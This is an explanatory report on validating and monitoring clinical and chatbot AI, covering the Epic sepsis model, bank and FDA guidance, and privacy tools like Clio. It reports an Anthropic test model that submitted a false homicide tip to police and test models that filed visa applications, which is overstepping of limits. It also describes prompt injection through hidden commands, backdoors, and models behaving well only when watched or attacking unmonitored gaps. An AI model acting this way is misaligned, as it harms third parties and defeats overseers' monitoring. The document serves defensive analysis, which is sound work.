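Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model itself, using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

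Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. About 7 per cent of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The records ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, because a warning has little value once treatment has begun.

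The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is random guessing. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

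Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. Both sides could call their results correct because they had tested the model against different outcomes.

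The Michigan study did not measure drift, so it does not show whether the model had become worse. If the model was this weak from the start, a chart with its first months as the baseline would have stayed flat even though the model missed two patients in three.

Later studies found that the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. External tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. So a hospital could not safely assume that either Epic's figure or Michigan's applied to its own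 patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the scores the model produced in live use. The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

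| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per correct warning of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts per correct warning of sepsis during the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

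The second row shows the risk of copying another site's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, even though both sites used software from the same supplier.

### What validation has to supply

Whether the figures in the table are good enough depends on what staff do with an alert. At Michigan, staff must assess 69 alerts for each correct one if an alert sends a nurse to the bedside because sepsis may begin within four hours, but eight if it puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. A hospital therefore has to define the intended use before choosing an acceptance standard for it. If the limit were ten alerts per correct one, all four sites would pass for the watchlist and fail for the bedside alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues fixed the share of cases caught at 60 per cent to compare sites, but they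 did not claim that this share is enough. A hospital has to decide that by weighing missed cases against the staff time taken up by false alarms.

The labelled cases must also represent the patients the system is meant to serve. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model detected 60 per cent of the rest, or about 42 per cent of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

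The labels also miss untreated cases, because the researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. For the same reason, alerts that prompted such orders may have made the model look more accurate.

An average can hide poor results for some patients, so validation needs results by subgroup. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. Even a study this large leaves performance uncertain for some groups. MetroHealth contributed 103,818 encounters, but only 30 involved an Asian patient with sepsis. If the model caught 18 of those 30, its true detection rate for the group could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent.

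Rare conditions with serious consequences are even harder to study by waiting for cases to appear. Suppose one woman in 10,000 screened has a fast-growing type of breast cancer, and the hospital screens 20,000 women a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the mammogram model misses at most one such cancer in ten, staff would need about 30 cases without a miss, which would take 15 years. A validation team can collect old images of 30 such cancers from many hospitals and run the model on them in an afternoon.

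Validation also includes examining how a system works. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, and Wong, Currey and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model with that input can get good results by repeating the doctor's suspicion. A reviewer could have raised this objection after reading the list of inputs, before the model had scored any patients.

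That reviewer should preferably not be the builder. Epic had chosen the model's inputs, the definition of sepsis and the test data, so its own test was unlikely to expose a problem with any of them. Outside researchers made different choices and got a different result. An independent reviewer is less likely to repeat the builder's mistaken assumptions, though independence does not guarantee a good test.

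### How US bank supervisors divide the work

US bank regulators have explained more explicitly than most how validation and monitoring fit together. Their April 2026 guidance, which replaced a text they had used since 2011, treats monitoring as part of validation (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

A bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults also needs the other two parts of validation, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis. Reviewers of conceptual soundness might question the assumption that a borrower's income predicts default equally well in a recession. The parts overlap, because the bank can compare predicted with actual defaults during development, as part of monitoring or in a separate test on past data. But tracking only the distribution of credit scores would neither make that comparison nor test the income assumption.

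The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. They judge validation by the rigour of the review, not by where the reviewers sit in the organisation. They warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and they advise further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. They still treat validation as important when a bank buys a model from a supplier, even though the bank may not receive the code or the data. Hospitals that buy a sepsis model face much the same limits.

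This guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of these systems.

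The OCC's framework of November 2026 fills part of the gap for generative AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it suggests a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when something material changes. It allows banks to adapt the older validation principles to systems whose answers vary or that depend on models a supplier keeps updating. It also suggests monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. But the framework guides examiners and creates no new requirements for banks.

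State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### What the FDA expects of medical devices

The FDA treats monitoring as an addition to the evidence a manufacturer gathers before sale. In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency warned that AI devices may perform worse in use and said that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring their performance. It has been more tentative about what the plan should contain. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency requested public comment in 2025 on performance metrics, data sources, monitoring tools and the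 triggers for reassessing a device. The FDA said the request was for discussion only and was not draft or final guidance. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the 2026 priorities of the agency's device centre, and describes them as yet to come.

The rules for planned changes are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it plans to make, how it will test each one and the effects it expects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Hogan Lovells reports that the agency also intended to finalise its guidance on such plans for medical devices in 2026.

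For the mammogram model, a plan might allow the supplier to recalibrate the threshold whenever a scanner manufacturer updates its software. It would specify in advance the test images, the highest acceptable recall rate and the lowest acceptable share of cancers found. Monitoring would then show when to run the test. The plan would not cover an unforeseen change, such as extending the model to a different kind of scan.

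### The case for validating in use

The argument that monitoring is the better form of validation is strong. Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST, list the need "to validate that an AI system is operating reliably and as expected" as their first reason for monitoring. They call for repeated validation after release and cite evidence that AI models can fall short in use even after the most rigorous testing.

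Epic's sepsis model supports the argument for evidence from live use. Epic developed and validated it on more than ten times as many encounters as there were hospitalisations in the Michigan study, but those patients came from other hospitals and earlier years. Only records from Michigan's own wards could show how the model performed there. The best evidence on the model's second version also comes from live use. OpenAI's GPT-4o update looked good in its launch tests, but the public noticed its sycophancy within days. The argument is even stronger for a chatbot for patients, because nobody can list in advance everything they will ask. Staff who write a test set before launch must partly guess how patients will use the chatbot, which a sample of real conversations can measure.

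This is a good argument about where evidence should come from, but it does not make drift detection a substitute for validation. The Michigan researchers used data from a working hospital, and they still had to define sepsis, label the cases and compare the result with Epic's published figure. Comparing this year's scores with last year's would not have shown them that the model was poor. Moving all validation to the period after release also means that an unfit model harms patients while staff collect enough cases to prove it is unfit. The bank regulators take account of both points by preferring validation before first use, with closer monitoring when a bank cannot wait.

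### When monitoring becomes continuing validation

A monitor can test fitness if it measures performance against a fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas set their limit at the baseline error rate plus a tolerance, so a system that has been wrong in 30 per cent of cases since its first day would pass. In the betting test of Timans and colleagues, the organisation chooses the permitted error rate. With the stake from the earlier example, the test would raise an alarm after about 20 graded answers if the hospital set that rate at 5 per cent and the chatbot was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

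An alarm shows that a system has failed the standard, but the absence of an alarm does not show that the system meets it. The hospital needs a test designed to show that. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the true failure rate is 5 per cent. With about 180 randomly chosen, correctly graded answers, the hospital would have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below the limit. If it repeated this test every quarter, a satisfactory chatbot would fail at least one of the four tests in a year more often than not. With about 290 answers per test, the chatbot would have a 95 per cent chance of passing each time.

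Such a programme counts as validation only if the labels arrive in time. Sepsis usually becomes apparent during the hospital stay, so a hospital could validate a sepsis model every few months. In breast screening, labels for missed cancers arrive late. Live data can keep the evidence on needless recalls up to date, but the evidence on missed cancers still depends largely on older, fully labelled images.

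The sample must also cover the whole intended use, including patients whom the model did not flag. Staff have to choose the error limit before they see the results. A hospital that measures 12 per cent errors and then decides that 15 per cent is acceptable has not shown that the error rate is acceptable. Somebody other than the project's sponsor should grade the cases, for the same reason that Epic's own test was not enough. Even a programme that meets all these conditions provides evidence only about situations that have occurred, so it cannot validate the chatbot for a ward that has not yet used it.

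### When a change calls for revalidation

Validation supports a claim about one version of a system, used for a specific purpose on certain kinds of cases and judged by a given definition of the correct answer. When any of these changes, the old evidence no longer fully applies.

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The supplier releases a new version or moves the threshold | Performance of the old and new versions on the same cases |
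| The purpose | Doctors begin to use a watchlist score to allocate intensive-care beds | The acceptance standard, then performance in the new decision |
| Patients or equipment | The hospital opens a cancer ward or updates a scanner | Performance on fresh labelled cases from the new setting |
| The correct answer | Clinicians adopt a new definition of sepsis | Performance after relabelling the test cases |
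| The evidence | Errors in live use exceed the limit | The cause, then every result that depended on it |

As an example of the fourth kind of change, Rotalinti and colleagues describe sepsis models that were trained with one hospital's definition of sepsis and performed poorly at hospitals that used another. They propose judging how serious a drift is by its speed, size, cause and effect. They give no numerical threshold for revalidation, and a suitable threshold would probably vary by use.

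Each hospital in the study had fine-tuned the second Epic model on local records before use, so the four health systems were using the same version but not identical models. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. Good results at four health systems cannot establish that it works at the rest, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each institution test it locally. They also show a practical way to compare versions. After the switch, the hospitals kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, so the researchers could test both models on the same patients without sending clinicians two sets of alerts.

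Repeating the full validation after every small change would be too expensive, especially for a chatbot whose provider updates the model often. A reasonable compromise is to run a fixed set of questions after each known or suspected change, and to repeat the full validation if the results shift or the change affects the intended use. The fixed set must be large enough to show that the new version is not appreciably worse. If both versions fail 5 per cent of the time, the hospital needs about 1,470 graded answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version's failure rate is less than 2 percentage points higher. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce that number.

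Staff should also check each version against the original acceptance standard. If they compare it only with the previous version and tolerate a rise in the failure rate of up to 2 percentage points, five updates can take that rate from 5 to 15 per cent without any of them exceeding the tolerance.

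## Why security and privacy need their own assurance

Validation tests a chatbot on the kinds of questions patients ask, but an attacker tries other questions until one works. Privacy is a different problem, because a hospital can mishandle patients' conversations without changing any of the chatbot's answers. In both cases, a serious failure may not show up in the statistics of ordinary use.

### Why ordinary traffic says little about attackers

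Suppose the hospital connects its chatbot to the booking system so that patients can look up and change their appointments. Somebody might now trick it into disclosing another patient's appointments. Let P(x) be the share of ordinary messages that read x, and f(x) the probability that message x causes a disclosure. Staff who sample ordinary traffic estimate the average

R = Σ P(x) f(x), summed over all messages,

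but an attacker looks for the message with the largest f(x). If one oddly worded message always works and ordinary users send it once in a billion messages, R is one in a billion. Even a service that received a million messages a day would see this disclosure only about once in three years. An attacker who knew the wording would succeed at the first attempt.

An attacker can use a program to search for the wording. If one in 1,000 attempts works, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Among a million messages a day, those attempts make up 0.3 per cent of traffic, too little to move most averages noticeably.

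Past attack rates are also a poor guide to future ones. If the hospital recorded 2,000 attempted attacks last year and none succeeded, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent for the success rate. That bound applies to next year only if next year's attempts resemble last year's, and attackers have good reason to try something else. The hospital may also become a more attractive target, for instance if it gives the chatbot access to prescriptions. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev points out in an article by the agency that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness elsewhere soon afterwards. The success rate can therefore jump from zero even if the hospital's system and patients have not changed.

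A count of past attacks also leaves out those that nobody noticed. If a system faces 1,000 crude attacks and 100 skilled ones, and its monitor detects 90 per cent of the crude attacks but only 5 per cent of the skilled ones, the log will show 905 attacks, five of them skilled. Staff reading the log would conclude that about one attack in 180 is skilled, when the true share is one in 11.

### The argument that no set of guardrails is complete

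Organisations try to block attacks with guardrails, which are checks that reject unacceptable prompts or outputs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) argues that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every prompt. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that can confirm a statement, such as "this prompt breaks our policy", only by verifying a proof of it. The first version of the argument assumes a system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. Such a system faces infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless text to one of them produces another. The second version assumes that prompt length is limited, as it is in real models, and that there are far fewer rules than possible prompts. Nobody could test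 every possible prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

Vassilev concludes that some prompt will always get past the guardrails. The proof does not give attackers a method for finding that prompt or show how hard it would be to find.

The formal result is narrower than the conclusion. In the proof, the checker cannot confirm a truth about how short a computer program could be and still produce a given prompt. Vassilev gives no formal step from that to whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that rejected every prompt would stop every attack, although it would make the chatbot useless.

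Experience supports the practical conclusion even without the theorem. Vassilev describes attacks that use ambiguous wording, fictional settings, extreme politeness or a gradual build-up over several messages, and cites research in which prompt attacks almost always succeeded against AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). An organisation that says its guardrails stop every attack therefore claims far more than testing could show.

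NIST's article presents the work as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of security. It recommends that specialists search constantly for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against what they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This monitoring is mainly a search for weaknesses, which a drift chart of ordinary traffic would not provide. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Evidence of security should therefore show how much skill, time and money an attack takes, which a failure rate among patients does not measure.

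### What monitoring contributes to security

Monitoring can reveal misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group similar conversations. The tool found a large group in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were acting together, and Anthropic removed them. The tool also helped identify accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission.

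An agent's calls to other software are often more informative than its text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes measures that staff can calculate from an agent's records, including the share of its actions that are unsafe and the share that fall outside its role. The booking chatbot should only look up and change appointments, so staff should receive an alarm the first time it tries to export a list of patients, without waiting for a statistically significant rise in such attempts. But this rule would miss an attacker who used the ordinary look-up function to read another patient's appointment.

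Records can also help staff work out how an attacker got in and what the attacker saw, if the hospital logs each message, each document the chatbot read, each tool call and the account involved. The hospital should keep these logs where the chatbot cannot alter them. Dehghantanha warns that an attacker might try to hide evidence, and that an insider could switch logging off.

### What needs other evidence

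Several other kinds of work supply evidence that records of past behaviour cannot.

| Work | Question | Evidence for the booking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who might attack, what do they want and how could they get in? | A list of possible attackers and routes, including the documents the chatbot reads |
| Adversarial testing | How much skill and effort does an attack take? | A record of what experts tried, how long they spent and what they obtained |
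| Access control | What could an attacker do after taking control of the chatbot? | Tests and reviews of the permissions on its database account |
| Supply-chain checks | Did every component come from the expected source, without tampering or known flaws? | Verified signatures on model files and an up-to-date list of software components |

Threat modelling covers attackers who never talk to the chatbot. Dehghantanha lists ordinary outside attackers, people who control content that the agent reads, people who tamper with its components, insiders, and attackers who have taken over a service it uses. In one example, a programming assistant downloads a project whose instructions contain a hidden command to fetch and run a harmful program. The user's request is innocent, so a monitor that examined only users' messages would miss the attack. For the hospital, the hidden command might be in a document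 that a patient uploads.

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, skilled people act as attackers. If three experts spend two weeks trying to obtain another patient's appointments from the hospital's chatbot and fail, the hospital has some evidence that attackers with similar skills, tools and time would also fail. It has much less evidence about better-equipped attackers or techniques invented later. New attack techniques and new chatbot functions are therefore reasons to repeat the test.

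Access control can support a stronger claim, one that covers every possible message. Dehghantanha advises developers to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The hospital can follow this advice by having the database, not the chatbot, decide which records to release. If the database releases only the logged-in patient's appointments, no wording can make the chatbot reveal anyone else's through that connection. Staff can confirm this by inspecting and testing the permissions, without estimating how often attackers will try. The claim still depends on the login system and the database working correctly.

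Supply-chain checks address tampering that may have no effect for years. If a model contains a backdoor, a monitor has nothing to detect until an attacker uses the trigger. A valid digital signature would show that the file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier's training data were clean. Ordinary software flaws are also a risk. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 software frameworks, and any one of those flaws could let an attacker run programs on the host computer.

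### Monitors need testing too

Attackers can target the security monitor too. Vassilev counts drift detection and anomaly detection as guardrails, so the argument about guardrails also applies to them. Rao and colleagues identify deceptive behaviour as a particular barrier to security monitoring, because a model might cooperate whenever it is likely to be caught. The monitor's records would then make the model look safer than it is.

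Gaps in coverage matter much more against an attacker than against an accidental fault. Suppose a monitor covers 95 per cent of an agent's activity and detects 80 per cent of harmful actions there. It would catch 76 per cent of harmful actions spread randomly across all the agent's activity, but none by an attacker who knows which 5 per cent is unmonitored and acts only there.

Outside testers have found such weaknesses at leading AI companies. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring, which is further evidence that monitors need testing.

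Testers can plant harmless imitations of attacks and count how many a monitor detects. If it detects all of 50 imitations, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most about 6 per cent of attacks like those. Testers should also try to evade the monitor using full knowledge of how it works, because an attacker may acquire that knowledge.

### Privacy failures that leave behaviour unchanged

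Suppose an employee copies the chatbot's conversations to a private laptop. The chatbot still gives the same answers at the same speed, with the same error rate. The same is true if the hospital passes conversations to an advertiser without a lawful reason, or keeps them for ten years after promising to delete them within one. The proof about invisible concept drift applies here too: if a monitor's input has the same distribution whether or not these things happen, the monitor's detection power cannot exceed its false alarm rate.

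Some privacy failures appear in a system's behaviour. If the chatbot gives one patient's phone number to another, software that scans its answers for personal details may catch the disclosure. Staff can also monitor how the hospital handles the records, for instance by logging who opens them and counting those kept past their deletion date. These checks show whether the hospital follows its own rules, but not whether the rules are lawful, since a hospital could delete every conversation on schedule and still have had no right to collect it.

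Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because it requires the hospital to keep records it might otherwise never have kept. A chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day produces 730,000 in two years, and many of them will mention symptoms, medicines or family problems. Rao and colleagues list this risk as a barrier to monitoring in general. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify someone, according to research they cite.

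### What a privacy review decides

A privacy review should take place before the hospital starts collecting the logs, and again before it uses them for something new. The answers in the table are examples, and the right ones depend on local law and on what the chatbot does.

| Decision | Question | Possible answer for the chatbot's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why does the hospital need the records? | To measure wrong answers and investigate faults, but not to advertise services |
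| Legal basis | What legal ground permits this use? | In the EU, one of six grounds in data-protection law, plus a further condition for health data |
| Minimisation | What is the least information that would serve the purpose? | A random sample of conversations, without names or phone numbers |
| Access | Who may read the records, and who checks on them? | Two trained graders, with a log of every conversation they open |
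| Retention | How long does the purpose require the records? | 30 days for full logs and a year for the graded sample |
| Deletion | How will the hospital make sure that the records are gone? | Automatic deletion that includes backups and the supplier's copies |

Statistical theory can help with data minimisation. If the hospital in the earlier example needs about 430 graded answers a month for its test, it could keep a random sample of that size and delete the rest after 30 days without weakening the test.

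However, a short retention period makes investigation harder. By the time Anthropic began to investigate its 2025 bugs, a 14-day log would no longer have covered the start of the first one. The hospital could keep technical details, such as the model version and the server, longer than the conversations, but reviewers would need to check that these details do not identify patients.

An organisation also needs to test whether aggregated data are anonymous before publishing them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) uses three criteria from draft European guidelines. No combination of details should single out one person, nobody should be able to match the data with information about that person held elsewhere, and the data should not support a specific conclusion about an individual. A table without names could still fail all three if it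 showed that one patient over 90 asked about a rare disease.

### How Clio aggregates conversations

Clio, the tool that found the coordinated accounts, was designed to show Anthropic how people use Claude without requiring staff to read their conversations. It works in stages:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information.
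2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar conversations.
3. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private information.
5. Another check by a language model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

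Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor scored the text at three stages and counted text as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

| Stage | Share containing private information |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Summaries of groups | None found |

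The fall from 10 to 1.5 per cent is large, but the last row is weaker evidence than it appears because each summary covers many conversations. If each group held about 100 conversations, as the paper assumes in its cost estimates, the auditor saw only about 50 group summaries. Finding no private information in 50 summaries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The auditor was also wrong on 2 per cent of a test set, so it may not measure very low rates accurately.

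Clio grouped conversations fairly accurately. It identified the correct broad topic for 94 per cent of 19,476 invented conversations and 84 per cent of a similar set about harmful subjects.

Clio's privacy protections also remove detail that a monitor might need. An analyst at the hospital could learn that many patients ask about fasting, but not that the chatbot gave one of them a dangerous answer. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Its summaries of long conversations sometimes omit topics, and it discards small groups, which removes the rare cases that may matter most for safety.

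For safety investigations, Anthropic omits the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. This lets Anthropic act against abusers, but the privacy results in the table do not apply to those investigations. A privacy review therefore has to assess each use of a tool separately.

### A later audit and an attack on Clio

By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it to let three outside research groups study Claude's users. According to Anthropic (2026), each group designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations and received only aggregated results. Staff reviewed every group summary before sharing it.

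Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic did not count the link as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

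*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests a more active attacker, who adds conversations to the data before Clio analyses them. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. An attacker who knew only a user's age, gender and one symptom could extract the user's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The attack succeeded less often on larger datasets, but its answers remained just as reliable. An automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

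Anthropic had considered this kind of attack and judged it impractical. It discloses the period a study covers only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act, and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's design in advance. They add that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

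The two results are compatible. The Imperial team worked from finished results, so it could not test an attack that has to begin before the analysis. The 65 per cent figure assumes that the target's conversation is in the data. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, the target's would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being included. The attack shows that Clio's layers of protection can fail together, but not how often an attacker would succeed against the live service. It also shows why an audit of ordinary conversations, such as the original test of 5,000, cannot establish that a tool is safe against an attacker.

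Some privacy methods give a mathematical guarantee instead. Under differential privacy, the result of an analysis must be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data are included. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person, and M is the analysis, then for every set S of possible results

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, an attacker who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a patient's data were included could raise that estimate to at most about 11 per cent after seeing the result. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, even if the attacker supplied all the other data.

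Differential privacy requires adding random noise to results. If each patient contributes one conversation, a standard way to reach an ε of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count of conversations. That hardly affects a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 50 very unreliable. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces detailed text instead of simple counts. Annamalai and colleagues point to another system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees, and doubt that Clio's protections will be enough without them.

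### What privacy costs an investigation

Stronger privacy can make faults harder to find. Anthropic reported that during the 2025 bugs, privacy controls kept engineers from examining some of the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults, especially exchanges that users had not submitted as feedback. The company does not estimate how much these controls delayed the diagnosis. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy.

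The same trade-off affects the accuracy of aggregated results. In the 2026 studies, a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and Anthropic found these errors hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. It removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions for this reason. The researchers had first tested their questions on readable public conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data because people used the model differently.

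Letting users choose which conversations to share is a reasonable compromise for debugging. When a patient reports a bad answer and lets staff read the exchange, engineers get the exact input they need to reproduce the fault. But they cannot tell from such reports how common the fault is. Asking a random sample of patients for permission would help, but those who asked about the most sensitive subjects might be the most likely to refuse.

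## Incident response after an alarm

An alarm does not change the system that set it off. It reduces harm only if somebody has the authority to intervene, a means of doing so that works, and enough time before the damage is done. Suppose that after the scanner update all of the mammogram model's 80 extra recalls per 1,000 women are needless. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year sees about 385 a week, so each week of delay sends about 31 healthy women for further tests:

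needless recalls ≈ 31 × (weeks to detect + weeks to confirm + weeks to contain)

If staff take one week to detect the rise, two to confirm its cause and one to get the supplier to change the threshold, the total is about 124 women. Halving the detection time would spare about 15 of them. A rule that let the head of radiology switch the model off on the day of the alarm, leaving radiologists to read the images alone, would spare about 93.

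Time to notify is a fourth interval, and it can last longer than containment. Women who have already received a recall letter will keep worrying, and some will have the tests, until the hospital writes to them again.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A 2026 case from an internal test at Anthropic shows how unequal these intervals can be. The company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a suspect.

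| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | 18 July, 11.27 p.m. | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic notifies the police | 7 October, according to the police; 8 October, according to Anthropic | 81 or 82 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, confirms the July date, the test setting, the date the police give for the notice and the date of the report. The discovery date comes from a police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which attributes the date to Anthropic. The one-day disagreement about the notice may depend on what counts as notice, since the company reportedly contacted the police on 7 October and met them the next day.

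Detection took 72 days, nearly nine-tenths of the time before the police knew. Even with an instant response after 28 September, they would have known only nine or ten days sooner. Confirmation may have taken all of that time, because Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete".

The model's instructions help explain the slow detection. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions would probably have passed the tip. The police did not notice the tip either, because it had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

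Time to contain is harder to define here. The test run had ended long before anybody discovered the tip, and the spam marking, which was not part of Anthropic's response, had kept the tip from detectives. The remaining risk was that something similar would happen in other tests. By 9 October, 11 days after the discovery, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

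Other tests had done something similar. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official as saying that an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application through a public form in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and learned of them on 8 October. If Anthropic had found the May application within a few weeks and stopped its test models from submitting real forms, it would probably have prevented both the false tip and the 19 later applications.

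### What each stage needs

Responders have to do several kinds of work, often at the same time. Monitoring supplies facts for each, but the organisation has to arrange everything else the work requires before an incident.

| Stage | What monitoring supplies | What to prepare beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The alarm and the records behind it | Staff time, and rules for which alarms come first |
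| Severity rating | An estimate of how many people the fault reached | A scale that also covers harm that nearly happened |
| Containment | The versions, functions or users involved | A version to restore, switches for single functions, and a person allowed to use them |
| Preservation of records | Logs of inputs, outputs and actions | Retention periods, and a way to suspend deletion |
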